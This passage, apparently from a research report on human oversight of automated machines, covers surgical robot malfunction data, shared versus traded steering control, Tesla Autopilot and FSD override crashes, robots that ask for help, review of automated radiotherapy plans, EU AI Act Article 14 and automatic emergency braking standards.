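| Instruments moving or failing unexpectedly | 1,078 | 3% | 9% |

System errors and video problems made up 7% of the reports but were involved in 59% of the conversions. A surgeon can often replace a broken instrument and continue, but cannot operate without a picture on the console. The last row includes both instruments that moved without a command and ones that failed to open, close or register with the system.

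*Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025) is a newer analysis covering January 2015 to June 2025. It found 66,651 reports for an estimated 15.9 million operations. There were 55.2 reports of injury, 3.1 of death, 21.8 of conversion and 2.1 of an abandoned operation per 100,000 operations. The earlier analysis's figures work out to about 45 conversions per 100,000. The robots may have become more reliable, but a change in what people report could also explain the fall.

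These rates are probably too low. Alemzadeh and colleagues noted that individual hospitals had published malfunction rates averaging 3%, about six times the rate in the database. Pham (2025) reports in *AUA 2025* that, in the manufacturer's records of 1.8 million da Vinci operations in 2022, teams abandoned 0.07% of operations and converted 0.05%. That is 70 abandoned operations per 100,000, more than 30 times the figure from the MAUDE reports, although the two sources may define an abandoned operation differently.

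Incident reports rarely record how many seconds passed between the fault, its recognition and the team's response, so even complete reporting would usually not show whether teams acted in time. A report that a surgeon converted after a system error could refer to a two-minute change or to one that followed half an hour of failed restarts. In one case that Alemzadeh and colleagues examined, an electronic part failed and the surgeon chose to move the camera by hand instead of converting. The operation became very long and the patient was injured, but several things had gone wrong, including inadequate training for such a fault.

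Ryan and colleagues have proposed a registry in which teams would fill in a one-page form after every emergency undocking, with details including how long it took to reach the patient. They estimate that 20 hospitals would perform about 16,000 robotic operations in two years, which would yield 16 emergency undockings at a rate of one in 1,000 operations, or 160 at one in 100. Staff who have just dealt with an emergency may misjudge how long it took, so theatre video, which the Dresden researchers used for their timings, would be more reliable.

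## Does steering together with the machine work better than taking over?

A takeover is slow partly because a person who has let go of the controls must get back to them. In shared control, the person never lets go. For example, a driver holds a steering wheel that the car is also turning, or a surgeon grips a cutting tool that a robot arm also holds. In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank called this "sharing" control, and used "trading" for when the person and the computer take turns.

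Sharing control removes most of the time needed to reach the controls. It may also help the person notice a problem, because a driver holding the wheel can feel the car begin an odd manoeuvre. The person still has to understand the problem and decide what to do. Sharing control takes continuous effort, so it suits surgeons and the drivers of Level 2 cars, who have to pay attention anyway, but it is no use to someone reading a book in a Level 3 car.

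### Blending two commands

The simplest way to share control is to take a weighted average:

**u = αh + (1 − α)m**

Here *h* is the person's command, *m* is the machine's, *α* is the person's share, between 0 and 1, and *u* is the command the vehicle carries out. If the driver steers 4 degrees left, the machine steers 2 degrees left, and *α* is 0.7, the wheels turn 3.4 degrees left. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) points out that trading control is the special case in which one party has the whole share.

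Blending makes the machine's mistakes harder to correct. To cancel a wrong command, a person with a share *α* of the control must steer (1 − *α*)/*α* times as far in the opposite direction. If the machine wrongly steers 3 degrees to the right, a driver with half the control must steer 3 degrees to the left just to keep the car straight. A driver with a 30% share must steer 7 degrees.

Blending can also turn two safe commands into a crash. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide approaches a stopped car of the same width in the middle of a wide road. To get past, its centre must be at least 1.8 metres to one side of the stopped car's centre. The driver aims 2.4 metres to the left and the machine aims 2.4 metres to the right, so either would leave a gap of 60 centimetres. With equal shares, the blended target is the middle of the stopped car. If the driver's share, *α*, is 0.7, the target is 0.96 metres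 to the left, and the cars still collide. The car gets past only if either the driver or the machine has at least 87.5% of the control.

*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) explains that in this kind of blending, the machine plans without regard to the person, and the system then averages the machine's single best plan with the person's input. The problem therefore begins before the averaging, since the machine may plan to go right even if going left would have been almost as good.

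*Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) proposed choosing the most probable combination of paths instead of an average. The method estimates how likely the person, the machine and everyone nearby are to follow each possible path. In a simplified version of the example, the machine might rate right at 60% and left at 40%, while the driver's steering suggests a 90% chance that they want to go left. Multiplying the probabilities for each direction gives 0.36 for left and 0.06 for right, so the car goes left.

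Trautman illustrated the method with thought experiments, which cannot show how well it works with real drivers. He also acknowledged that nobody knows the joint probabilities in advance, so the machine has to approximate them. A poor estimate of what the driver wants could make the machine swerve the wrong way.

AURA, the pavement-robot system from the second section, also lets the operator shape the plan by giving instructions, from which its network generates the robot's movements. Instructions given as arrows showing speed and direction produced the most accurate predictions of where human operators had driven, while typed instructions were less precise. This is closer to supervision than to shared control, since the operator doesn't control the wheels directly.

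The 44% reduction in takeovers was measured on recorded video, with software deciding when a person would have needed to step in. Ma and colleagues also tested AURA on 16 real routes totalling about 2.8 kilometres. People operated the robot 1.7% of the time with AURA, compared with 9.7% with the best of three other systems. These percentages measure how much work the operators did, and give little indication of whether they could react in time to a sudden hazard.

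### Forces on the steering wheel

In haptic shared control, a motor applies a force to the steering wheel that the driver can feel. The motor usually pushes harder the further the wheel is from the machine's target angle. If it adds 0.2 newton metres for each degree of difference, a driver who holds the wheel 10 degrees from the target feels a push of 2 newton metres. The driver can give way, or push back and keep the wheel in place. Unlike in command blending, the wheel's position always matches what the car is doing.

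*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared this arrangement with trading control. Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36 wore a virtual reality headset and drove along a simulated country road at a fixed 50 km/h. They had to overtake slower traffic while avoiding oncoming vehicles. Each person made four automated drives in each mode. On every drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning and would have hit the rider if the driver had done nothing.

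In the shared mode, both the driver and the machine could turn the wheel throughout. In the traded mode, the machine stopped steering when the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres, a light touch, and began steering again once the driver had eased off for more than a second.

Drivers reacted sooner in the shared mode, by 1.33 standard deviations, a large effect. Their strongest push on the wheel was 0.57 standard deviations weaker, and their time to collision with the motorcyclist was slightly longer (0.35 standard deviations). George and colleagues found no clear difference in how smoothly the car moved or how much the driver and machine pushed against each other.

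The reaction times probably exaggerate the benefit. In the shared mode, drivers counted as reacting when they and the machine pushed in opposite directions, but in the traded mode they counted as reacting when the machine gave up control. A driver in the shared mode who was merely holding the wheel firmly might have counted as reacting early. The advantage was much smaller when measured by time to collision, which doesn't have this problem.

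The experiment also did not test drivers after a long period without failures, when supervision is hardest. The experimenters had told the drivers that the system might cause collisions, and it failed on every drive, about 14 minutes of driving in all. Drivers who have gone months without a failure may hold the wheel loosely and let the car steer. Many of the Autopilot drivers who hit emergency vehicles had their hands on the wheel, so holding the wheel is not enough to keep a driver engaged.

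Continuous guidance can also make people dependent on it. In 2015 Sebastiaan Petermeijer and colleagues had 32 people drive a simulator with several kinds of steering guidance, then switched the guidance off unexpectedly. Continuous guidance kept drivers closer to the lane centre than guidance that acted only when they strayed towards the lane edges. However, drivers steered worse for a short time after continuous guidance stopped, which did not happen with the other kind.

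Some drivers offset the safety benefit of steering guidance by going faster. Timo Melman and colleagues tested 24 people on a narrow, winding simulated road in 2017. With continuous guidance, their average distance from the lane centre fell from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres, but their average speed rose from 105.7 to 113.3 km/h. The higher speed lengthens the braking distance by about 15%, which matters more in an emergency than a centimetre of lane position. Fading out the guidance at high speed prevented the speed increase.

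These experiments mildly favour sharing control over trading it back and forth when the driver has to watch the road anyway. They do not show that sharing control prevents crashes on real roads, where failures are rare and drivers choose how much effort to put in.

Sharing control may also help during the few seconds of a conventional takeover. In *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (2020), drivers put down a phone after a takeover request, and the car began to transfer control once it detected a firm grip on the wheel. *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy* (2021) describes a display that turns amber during a shared phase, with a spoken or written message telling the driver to steer with the car. Such designs could reduce the effect of a clumsy first steering movement, but the driver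 still needs time to respond to the request.

### Boundaries for a surgeon's tool

In surgery, the machine can leave the surgeon's movements alone until the tool reaches a boundary. These boundaries are the virtual fixtures mentioned in the first section. Louis Rosenberg developed the idea at a US Air Force laboratory in the early 1990s and compared it to a ruler guiding a pencil.Knee replacement shows how such a boundary works:

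1. Before the operation, the surgeon plans the cuts on a scan of the patient's bones.
2. In theatre, the team touches points on the bone with a tracked probe so that the computer can match the bone to the scan.
3. The surgeon moves the cutter by hand, and the robot arm follows with little resistance.
4. If the cutter reaches the planned boundary, the arm pushes back.

The pushing force usually grows with the distance past the boundary. If it grows by 20 newtons per millimetre, a surgeon who pushes the tool with 30 newtons can move it 1.5 millimetres past the boundary. Designers can start the resistance before the boundary or stop the cutter when it gets there.

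This division of work suits the different reaction times of the surgeon and the machine. A tool that slips at 20 millimetres per second travels 5 millimetres before the surgeon can react, but a control loop running 1,000 times a second can begin to push back after 0.02 millimetres. The surgeon still decides where to cut and when to stop, since those decisions are slower.

Randomised trials suggest that boundaries improve accuracy. In 2006 Justin Cobb and colleagues reported a trial of Acrobot, a robot with this kind of boundary, in 28 partial knee replacements. All the knees in the robot group were within 2 degrees of the planned leg alignment, compared with 40% in the conventional group, but the robot operations took longer.

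A larger trial, published by Stuart Bell and colleagues in 2016, compared a Mako robot arm with conventional instruments in 120 patients. The front-to-back tilt of the part fixed to the shin bone was within 2 degrees of the plan in 80% of the robot group and 22% of the conventional group. Two years after surgery, however, the two groups' knees worked about equally well overall.

Both trials compared shared-control surgery with surgery done without a robot, so they cannot show whether a surgeon holding the tool is safer than one watching a robot cut by itself. They also did not measure what happens in an emergency.

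A boundary also has to be in the right place. If the computer has misplaced the bone by 2 millimetres, the surgeon feels a firm wall in the wrong place and may trust it. Positioning a boundary around soft tissue is harder because the tissue moves. In the telesurgery experiment by Nankaku and colleagues, the target moved fast enough to shift about 3 millimetres in a quarter of a second. A boundary that lagged behind such movement by a quarter of a second could leave part of a blood vessel exposed.

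### Cancelling the steering without noticing

When a person and a machine share a control, the machine may treat an accidental nudge as an instruction to stop steering. In 55 of the crashes it examined in detail for its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA found that drivers appeared to have switched off the automatic steering accidentally or without realising it. The speed control stayed on, so the car kept going at its set speed with nobody steering.

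In some of the 55 crashes, one push exceeded the override threshold and the car drifted out of its lane. In others, several smaller inputs changed the car's direction. In 43 cases, the car crashed less than 5 seconds after the override. None of the 55 crashes was fatal.

The drift itself can take much less than 5 seconds. At 70 mph, a car pointing 1 degree away from its lane moves sideways at about 0.55 metres per second. If its side is 0.9 metres from the lane marking, it reaches the marking in about 1.6 seconds. The average takeover in the experiments took 2.72 seconds, and most of those drivers had received a request to take over.

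Autopilot also resisted manual steering before it disengaged. NHTSA said this resistance could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. The sequence is awkward because the driver first feels the car holding its course, then has to steer alone. The other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested paused lane centring while the driver steered, then resumed it automatically.

Many owners do not know how their own car responds when they steer with partial automation on. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes a survey of 1,260 regular users of systems from four manufacturers. The systems differed in how they responded when a driver steered gently from one side of the lane to the other.

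| System | Response to gentle steering within the lane | Hands-free use |
|---|---|---|
| Ford BlueCruise | Keeps helping, while the driver chooses the position | Under certain conditions |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist (version surveyed) | Keeps helping, while the driver chooses the position | No |
| General Motors Super Cruise | Stops centring; can resume once the driver returns to the centre and stops steering | Under certain conditions |
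| Tesla Autopilot | Stops centring; the driver must switch it on again | No |

Most owners in every group thought their system kept helping. For Tesla owners, that mistake could lead directly to the kind of crash NHTSA described, because a driver who nudges the wheel and believes the car is still steering has no reason to take over.

The survey also asked what owners would do if they came up behind a pickup towing a trailer close to their lane. Owners of the Ford and Nissan systems were 40% less likely than other owners to expect to keep driving hands-free if the trailer held steady, and 48% less likely if it was weaving. IIHS suggested that drivers may avoid steering if they have to keep switching the system back on.

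These are stated intentions, and people who buy different makes may differ in other ways. Cooperative steering also helps only drivers who try to correct the car. It did not prevent the two fatal BlueCruise crashes, in which neither driver steered at all.

### A full press of the accelerator

NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) describes a crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 involving a Tesla Model 3 that was using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system. The car was on a residential street with a 30 mph limit when the driver pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode the system and made the car speed up. The street ended at a junction where traffic had to turn right, but the car went straight on and hit a house at more than 70 mph, and a 76-year-old woman inside died.

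The driver told police that he had engaged Autopilot, according to The Express Tribune's *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (2026). A Tesla executive had already said publicly that the driver overrode the system with the accelerator, and the recovered data supported this. ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026) reported that police arrested the driver for manslaughter on 1 July and that he had not entered a plea by mid-July.

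The safety board's findings are preliminary, and it has not determined the probable cause or said why the driver pressed the pedal. He may have meant to accelerate, mistaken the pedal for the brake or been unable to control his foot. The pedal-position data are consistent with all three. They do show that the system let a driver's command take priority even when it took the vehicle to more than twice the speed limit on a street that was about to end.

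### Should the machine yield or resist?

A person who remains responsible for the outcome needs enough authority to change it. The case for the machine yielding to that person is strongest when the machine is wrong. In the simulator experiment by George and colleagues, the machine had failed to account for the motorcyclist, so resisting the driver would have pushed the car towards the rider. The crews of the two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that crashed faced a similar problem when MCAS kept undoing their corrections.

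Drivers dislike it when the machine steers against them. In George and colleagues' experiment, drivers felt less understood by the car the more their steering forces conflicted with the machine's. Some said that forces against their intention made them feel that the car was taking control away. If drivers turn the system off for that reason, they lose its help.

The case for resisting the driver starts with Trautman's example of a different mistake, in which a driver looks up from a phone, wrongly thinks the car is about to crash and jerks the wheel. A car that trades control would give the driver full control at that moment, perhaps on a narrow street full of pedestrians. A car that ignored unsafe commands would stay on course.

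But the machine has to identify unsafe commands correctly, or the safeguard against careless people can also block people who have information the machine lacks. In another of Trautman's examples, a person steering a robot through a crowded hallway hears that a lift is coming and knows that the crowd is about to move. The robot predicts a collision, ignores the command to go straight ahead and ends up caught at the edge of the crowd.

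A driver's physical effort is an ambiguous sign of how much the machine should help. *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020) describes a system that estimates grip strength from the driver's forearm muscles. In one version the guidance weakens as the grip tightens, and in the other it strengthens. Both rules are plausible because a tight grip could mean that the driver wants control or is struggling and needs help.

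A single threshold has similar problems. A low one lets a knee or a tired hand cancel the automatic steering, while a high one makes a driver avoiding a motorcyclist turn the wheel against strong resistance. Pausing the automatic steering and then resuming it avoids some accidental cancellations, but the car could steer back towards a hazard that only the driver has seen. One participant in George and colleagues' experiment reported that the car returned to its lane too early and nearly caused a crash.

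A sensible compromise would depend on what happens if the machine misreads the driver. Yielding to gentle steering within the lane does little harm if the car then resumes its help, which is close to what IIHS recommends in *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road*. If a push on the wheel does cancel the steering assistance, the car should tell the driver clearly and immediately, and should not keep driving at its set speed. The car should nearly always yield when the driver brakes, because an unnecessary stop is usually less dangerous than a missed one.

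The car should put up more resistance to a full press of the accelerator towards a house. A driver may occasionally need hard acceleration, for example to clear a railway crossing, so a complete block could also kill someone. The car could instead limit acceleration when its map and sensors both show that the road ends, and let the driver override the limit with a second, deliberate action. This would delay a driver with a good reason to accelerate, but one mistaken press of the pedal would no longer be enough to send the car into a building.

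## Can a person supervise by approving plans and setting limits?

In shared control, a person helps control the machine while it moves. The person can instead make the main decisions beforehand by approving a plan, setting limits on things like speed and force, and choosing pause points where the machine must stop and wait. Between those points, the machine works on its own.

A person who approves plans and sets limits can do much of the thinking before the system moves, so it doesn't use up the time available to react. For example, a surgeon can spend five minutes studying a robot's plan without the delay harming anyone, as long as the patient is stable. Once the robot starts, the surgeon still has to react in time to anything the plan and the limits do not cover.

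### What a surgeon approves in water-jet surgery

AquaBeam, the water-jet robot mentioned earlier, treats an enlarged prostate by cutting away tissue that blocks the flow of urine. According to *Updates in Urologic Robot Assisted Surgery*, the surgeon first inspects the bladder through a scope, brings the jet's probe to the bladder neck and anchors the arm that holds it. An ultrasound probe in the rectum then maps the prostate before the cutting starts.

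The surgeon uses this map to define the tissue that the jet will remove. According to *Surgical robotic systems*, the software combines the surgeon's outline with a length, depth and width calculated from the ultrasound. *Integrated management strategies for benign prostatic hyperplasia* explains that the surgeon shapes the zone to spare the bladder neck, the ejaculatory ducts and the external sphincter, a muscle that holds back urine.

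The robot then turns the jet and moves it lengthwise to cut out the planned shape. *Treatment Algorithm for Management of Benign Prostatic Obstruction* summarises a randomised trial in which the cutting took 4 minutes, compared with 27 minutes in the standard operation, where the surgeon removes the tissue by hand. Both operations took about the same time overall (33 and 36 minutes), so most of the robotic operation was spent on other work, such as planning and controlling bleeding.

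The surgeon holds down a foot pedal to keep the jet running while watching live ultrasound, and releases it to stop the jet. A one-second reaction time is about 0.4% of a 4-minute cut, a far smaller share than in the rabbit operations by Yee and colleagues. But one second of cutting in the wrong place could injure the sphincter, so a correct outline protects the patient better than a fast reaction.

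In the trial, 10% of men lost the ability to ejaculate after water-jet surgery, compared with 36% after the standard operation. This is consistent with the outline protecting the tissue the surgeon meant to spare, but the two operations also cut differently, so the trial cannot show how much of the difference is due to planning.

The operation pauses naturally after the jet's first pass. In the Italian hospitals covered by *Aquablation/AquaBeam Waterjet Therapy for Benign Prostatic Hyperplasia*, surgeons looked at how much tissue remained and decided whether to make another pass. A cautious first outline makes sense because surgeons can remove more tissue on a second pass but cannot replace what they have removed.

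### Choosing limits and pause points

The machine checks limits inside its fast control loops, so it can enforce them faster than any person could. Different limits guard against different errors. A cap on force stops a position controller from pressing ever harder on an unexpected obstacle. A forbidden region protects only the blood vessels that the surgeon has noticed and marked. A condition can block an action in the wrong circumstances, like the rule in the rabbit experiments that allowed cutting current only when the instrument's jaw was closed.

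Pause points limit how far a robot can follow a mistaken plan before someone reviews it. Suppose a robot makes a 40-millimetre cut at 5 millimetres per second, and the surgeon needs 5 seconds to review each stage. If the robot pauses every 10 millimetres, an error can continue for at most 10 millimetres before a review, and the three pauses add 15 seconds to 8 seconds of cutting. Pausing every 2 millimetres would reduce the possible error to 2 millimetres, but it would add 95 seconds and require 19 nearly identical approvals, and the surgeon might pay little attention to the later ones.

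The machine must also be able to wait safely at a pause point. A suturing robot, for example, can wait between stitches, but if it stops with the needle halfway through moving tissue, the needle could tear the tissue.

### When do operators interrupt a robot?

A person who starts a robot still has to judge when to interrupt it. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka et al., 2025) studied this judgment in 27 people (11 novices, 11 with intermediate experience and 5 experienced). Each person watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnel systems, where it eventually got stuck or chose a poor route. They could redirect it once per tunnel system by placing a waypoint on the map. Everyone saw the same recorded movements until they intervened, and the researchers then ran the simulation forward to measure how much ground the robot covered.

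Novices intervened earlier than intermediate or experienced operators. They responded to obvious signs, such as the robot stopping near a wall, while experienced operators gave it more time to free itself. The robot covered more ground with help from experienced or intermediate operators than alone. Help from novices made no clear difference, but the novices who rated their confidence averaged 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experienced group's 6.8. In one tunnel, where the robot's main mistake came near the end, it did better without human help.

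The experienced group was very small. The statistical analysis also appears to treat all 108 runs as independent, even though each person did four, which would make the differences look more certain than they are. Waiting did little harm in these tunnels, because a stuck robot only loses time. A surgeon who waited to see whether an instrument would correct itself near an artery could miss the response deadline. Where harm comes quickly, a preset limit or pause point guides timing better than an operator's sense of when to step in.

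### Robots that ask before they act

Most participants in the tunnel study, especially the novices, preferred the robot to ask for help. Asking is easiest when the robot can wait for the answer. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model. If someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls, it should ask which one, since the wrong choice could start a fire. The method keeps every option that passes a calibrated threshold. If only one option remains, the robot acts; otherwise it asks.

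*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) extended this to a robot arm that might interpret an instruction correctly but be unable to carry it out. The system predicts the results of ten possible movements, describes them in words and uses a model to estimate how well each description fits the instruction. "None of the above" is also an option, and if it is the only one that remains, a person corrects the arm's movements by hand.

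To set the threshold, the researchers labelled the correct choices in 80 example runs and recorded the lowest probability the model gave any correct choice in each run. They wanted the robot to keep the correct choices at least 85% of the time, so they set the threshold at a value that the recorded probability reached in 69 of the 80 runs. If the threshold were 0.2, the robot would keep every option with a probability of 0.2 or higher. The 85% guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the examples, and even then the robot can leave out a correct option up to 15% of the time.

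When the arm sorted cups, people intervened in 6% of its steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% with an older method that asked for help when several networks disagreed. These figures understate the effort of answering because they count each question as a single step. With ambiguous instructions, asking raised the success rate by about 15 percentage points, a difference of only three trials in 20.

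More questions do not always bring better results. *PACT* (2026) compared several ways for an assistant robot to decide when to ask, and with one of them, the robot asked often without a matching gain in accuracy.

### Asking while the machine is moving

A driverless taxi that has stopped for remote advice can usually wait, but a machine that keeps moving needs the answer before it reaches the problem:

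**warning time > time for the person to answer + machine response time**

As with drivers' time budgets, the answer time here should be a high percentile, such as the time within which 99% of answers arrive, rather than the mean.

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) measured how people respond to a real robot. Twenty people supervised a four-legged robot exploring outdoors while they also checked photographs of objects it had found. Each person did three ten-minute sessions. In one, the robot never asked for help. In another, it asked after barely moving for 12 seconds or finding no new ground for 10 seconds. In the third, it used a learned policy to ask when it seemed unlikely to progress alone and the person seemed likely to help.

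| Average per session | No requests | Fixed rules | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests that led to help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Workload score (lower is easier) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned policy interrupted people less and got more from each interruption, but more than a third of its requests still led to no useful help. After a request, the robot took an average of 11.0 seconds (standard deviation 10.4) to resume effective exploration. If these times follow a lognormal distribution, half the recoveries took less than 8 seconds, but 5% took more than 30 seconds and 1% more than 51 seconds. Under the same assumption, a robot that allowed only 11 seconds would run out of time in about a third of cases. Recovery time includes the robot's movement as well as the person's answer,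 so the answers alone took less time.

It is less clear that robots can foresee trouble early enough. In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) audited systems that raise an alarm when a robot seems likely to fail. Many tests stop as soon as the robot succeeds but let failed attempts run to a time limit, so an alarm that goes off late in the run will catch most failures without using a camera or other sensor. On one task, such an alarm scored 0.97 for balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that triggered no alarm), while the detector under test scored 0.71.

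The clock did not significantly outperform the detector on any of five tasks when the score rewarded early alarms, so the detector may have picked up more than elapsed time. But Li and colleagues concluded that useful warning of the onset of failure has not been established. *ReAP* (2026) shows examples, such as a cloth slipping from a gripper, in which a monitor that predicts risk raised the alarm before one that detects visible failure. Because these examples were selected, they cannot show how often this happens or whether the extra time would be enough for a person to respond.

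### What can go wrong with an approved plan?

A plan covers only what somebody foresaw, and a request for help depends on the machine detecting that it is in difficulty. Uber's car in Tempe predicted no conflict with the pedestrian until shortly before the crash, so nothing would have triggered a request before then. Limits that do not depend on detection offer some protection. A low speed limit, for example, gives everyone more time regardless of what the car detects ahead.

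People can also approve a bad plan. Radiotherapy is a good test of this because physicists check each plan before the machine delivers any radiation. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, gave five physicists 20 automatically generated prostate treatment plans, five of which contained planted errors. The physicists caught 80% of the wrong doses and never flagged a correct dose as wrong.

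The five physicists did much worse at checking the margin, a border around the target that allows for movement and other uncertainties. In four plans it was 3 millimetres all round instead of 4 millimetres at the back and 6 elsewhere. Two did not comment on margins, so they missed all four errors. The other three caught all four but also wrongly flagged 14, 11 and 6 of the 16 correct plans. Half of the plans had labels identifying the margins as standard or non-standard, but the labels did not help.

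No machine was moving while the physicists reviewed the plans. Approving a plan in advance therefore removes the time pressure, but it does not make errors easy to see. All five physicists came from one institution, and they did not receive the form on which the user had entered the margin. A clinic that checks the form might catch more errors.

A reviewer can notice a problem and still approve the plan. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, one radiation therapist pointed out every planted error in a set of scans but, distracted by the surroundings, approved them all. Repetition could make this worse, since a person who has approved hundreds of good plans has little reason to expect a bad one.

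Court and colleagues suggested giving each hospital its own default margins and warning users who change them. The planning software already limited the values users could enter, but the allowed range included the wrong margin. Narrower limits would catch more such mistakes but would also block some unusual but correct plans. Using several different checks also catches more errors than using one. *Development and validation of a checklist* cites a study in which physicists' reviews caught 63% of errors, while all the checks together caught 97%.

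Finally, a good plan can go out of date:

**time the plan stays valid = margin for movement ÷ speed at which the scene shifts**

If tissue drifts at 0.5 millimetres per second and the plan allows for 3 millimetres of movement, the plan is valid for 6 seconds. A surgeon who needs 10 seconds to approve it will always approve an outdated plan.

Replanning can solve this if the surgeon approves something that stays valid when the path changes, such as which vessel to clip and how far the instrument may go. The robot can then update its route as the tissue moves. If no route stays within the limits, the robot should stop and ask. Because the surgeon has not checked the exact route, the limits must be tight enough that any permitted route is acceptable. Approvals should also expire, as May Mobility's remote commands do.

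### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, currently requires that people be able to effectively oversee systems it classes as high-risk "during the period in which they are in use" (European Commission, *Article 14*). The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it for problems, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override it, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article sets no response time.

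The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements, which were due to start in August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as biometrics and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) lists medical devices in the second group, so that group would include high-risk surgical robots. Models on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The Commission can limit some requirements where medical-device law gives equivalent protection.

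Article 14 will not apply directly to cars, because the Act lists vehicle legislation in a part that leaves such requirements to each sector's own rules. The 2026 changes moved machinery to the same part, and EU lawmakers have told the Commission to write matching requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

Approval in advance could satisfy part of Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The article allows manufacturers to build oversight measures into a product, and the Act's introductory text mentions operating constraints that the system cannot override, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. But approval before the operation is probably not enough, because the article also requires oversight during use and a way to stop the system. Water-jet surgery comes closer to meeting these requirements, since the surgeon approves the outline, watches the cutting and can halt it. A stop button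 would not help with a robot that could do serious damage in a tenth of a second, because nobody could press it in time.

It is hard to tell from the text whether such a button counts as effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that inspectors can check documents and accuracy against set standards, but that traditional methods cannot easily test whether oversight is effective. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), has warned against assuming that operators will always detect anomalies. The manufacturer of a surgical robot could combine the drift test suggested earlier with a test of approval, planting errors in plans and counting how many surgeons approve the flawed plans.

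## When should the machine act without waiting for a person?

When a response is needed sooner than any person could react, the machine has to brake, stop or limit its own motion. Automatic protection can also help when a person had time to act but was looking elsewhere. Deciding when to trigger it is hard because a machine that acts early will sometimes do so unnecessarily, but waiting longer may leave too little time to prevent the harm.

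### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking is the most familiar example in cars. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* describes a system that uses sensors to detect an imminent crash, then applies the brakes if the driver has not, or adds force if the driver is braking too gently.

The main advantage of letting the machine act without waiting for a person is a shorter response time. At 62 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond covers 42 metres before braking, and hard braking at 7 m/s² takes another 55 metres. A system that responds in 0.2 seconds covers less than 6 metres before braking, so it can stop in about 60 metres, while the driver needs about 97.

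Nearly all new cars in the United States have some form of automatic braking, partly because 20 carmakers promised in 2016 to fit it. They have now met their final goal, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), but the standard they agreed to is low. A system qualifies if it slows the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car that approaches the target at 25 mph and hits it at 15 would therefore pass, though many current systems do much better.

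The US standard FMVSS 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024, is far stricter. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, list its main requirements for new cars and light trucks:

- avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph
- brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians
- detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness.

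One of the tests in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024) has a pedestrian cross from behind an obstruction. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

Most carmakers have until September 2029 to comply with the automatic emergency braking standard. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* proposed moving that date to September 2031. Despite the title, the change is not final, and the public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register. The agency cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. A carmakers' association has also challenged the standard in court, but the case has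 been on hold since February 2025.

Perez (2026) reported in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the proposal "an unnecessary delay". The test results support arguments on both sides. They suggest that many cars would fail the standard today, but also that current systems are weakest at night and at high speed, conditions like those of the two fatal BlueCruise crashes.

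### Keeping a safe distance

Emergency braking works only if the car still has room to stop. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposes a set of rules for keeping that room, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The rules are meant as a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care. They aim to ensure that the car never causes a crash, but they don't promise that it will never be in one, because a car boxed in by traffic cannot stop others from hitting it.

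For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is:

**d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)**

Here *v_r* and *v_f* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates at no more than *a* during that time and then brakes at *b* or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than *B*. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that the formula includes acceleration because the worst case is that the rear car is speeding up when the front car brakes.

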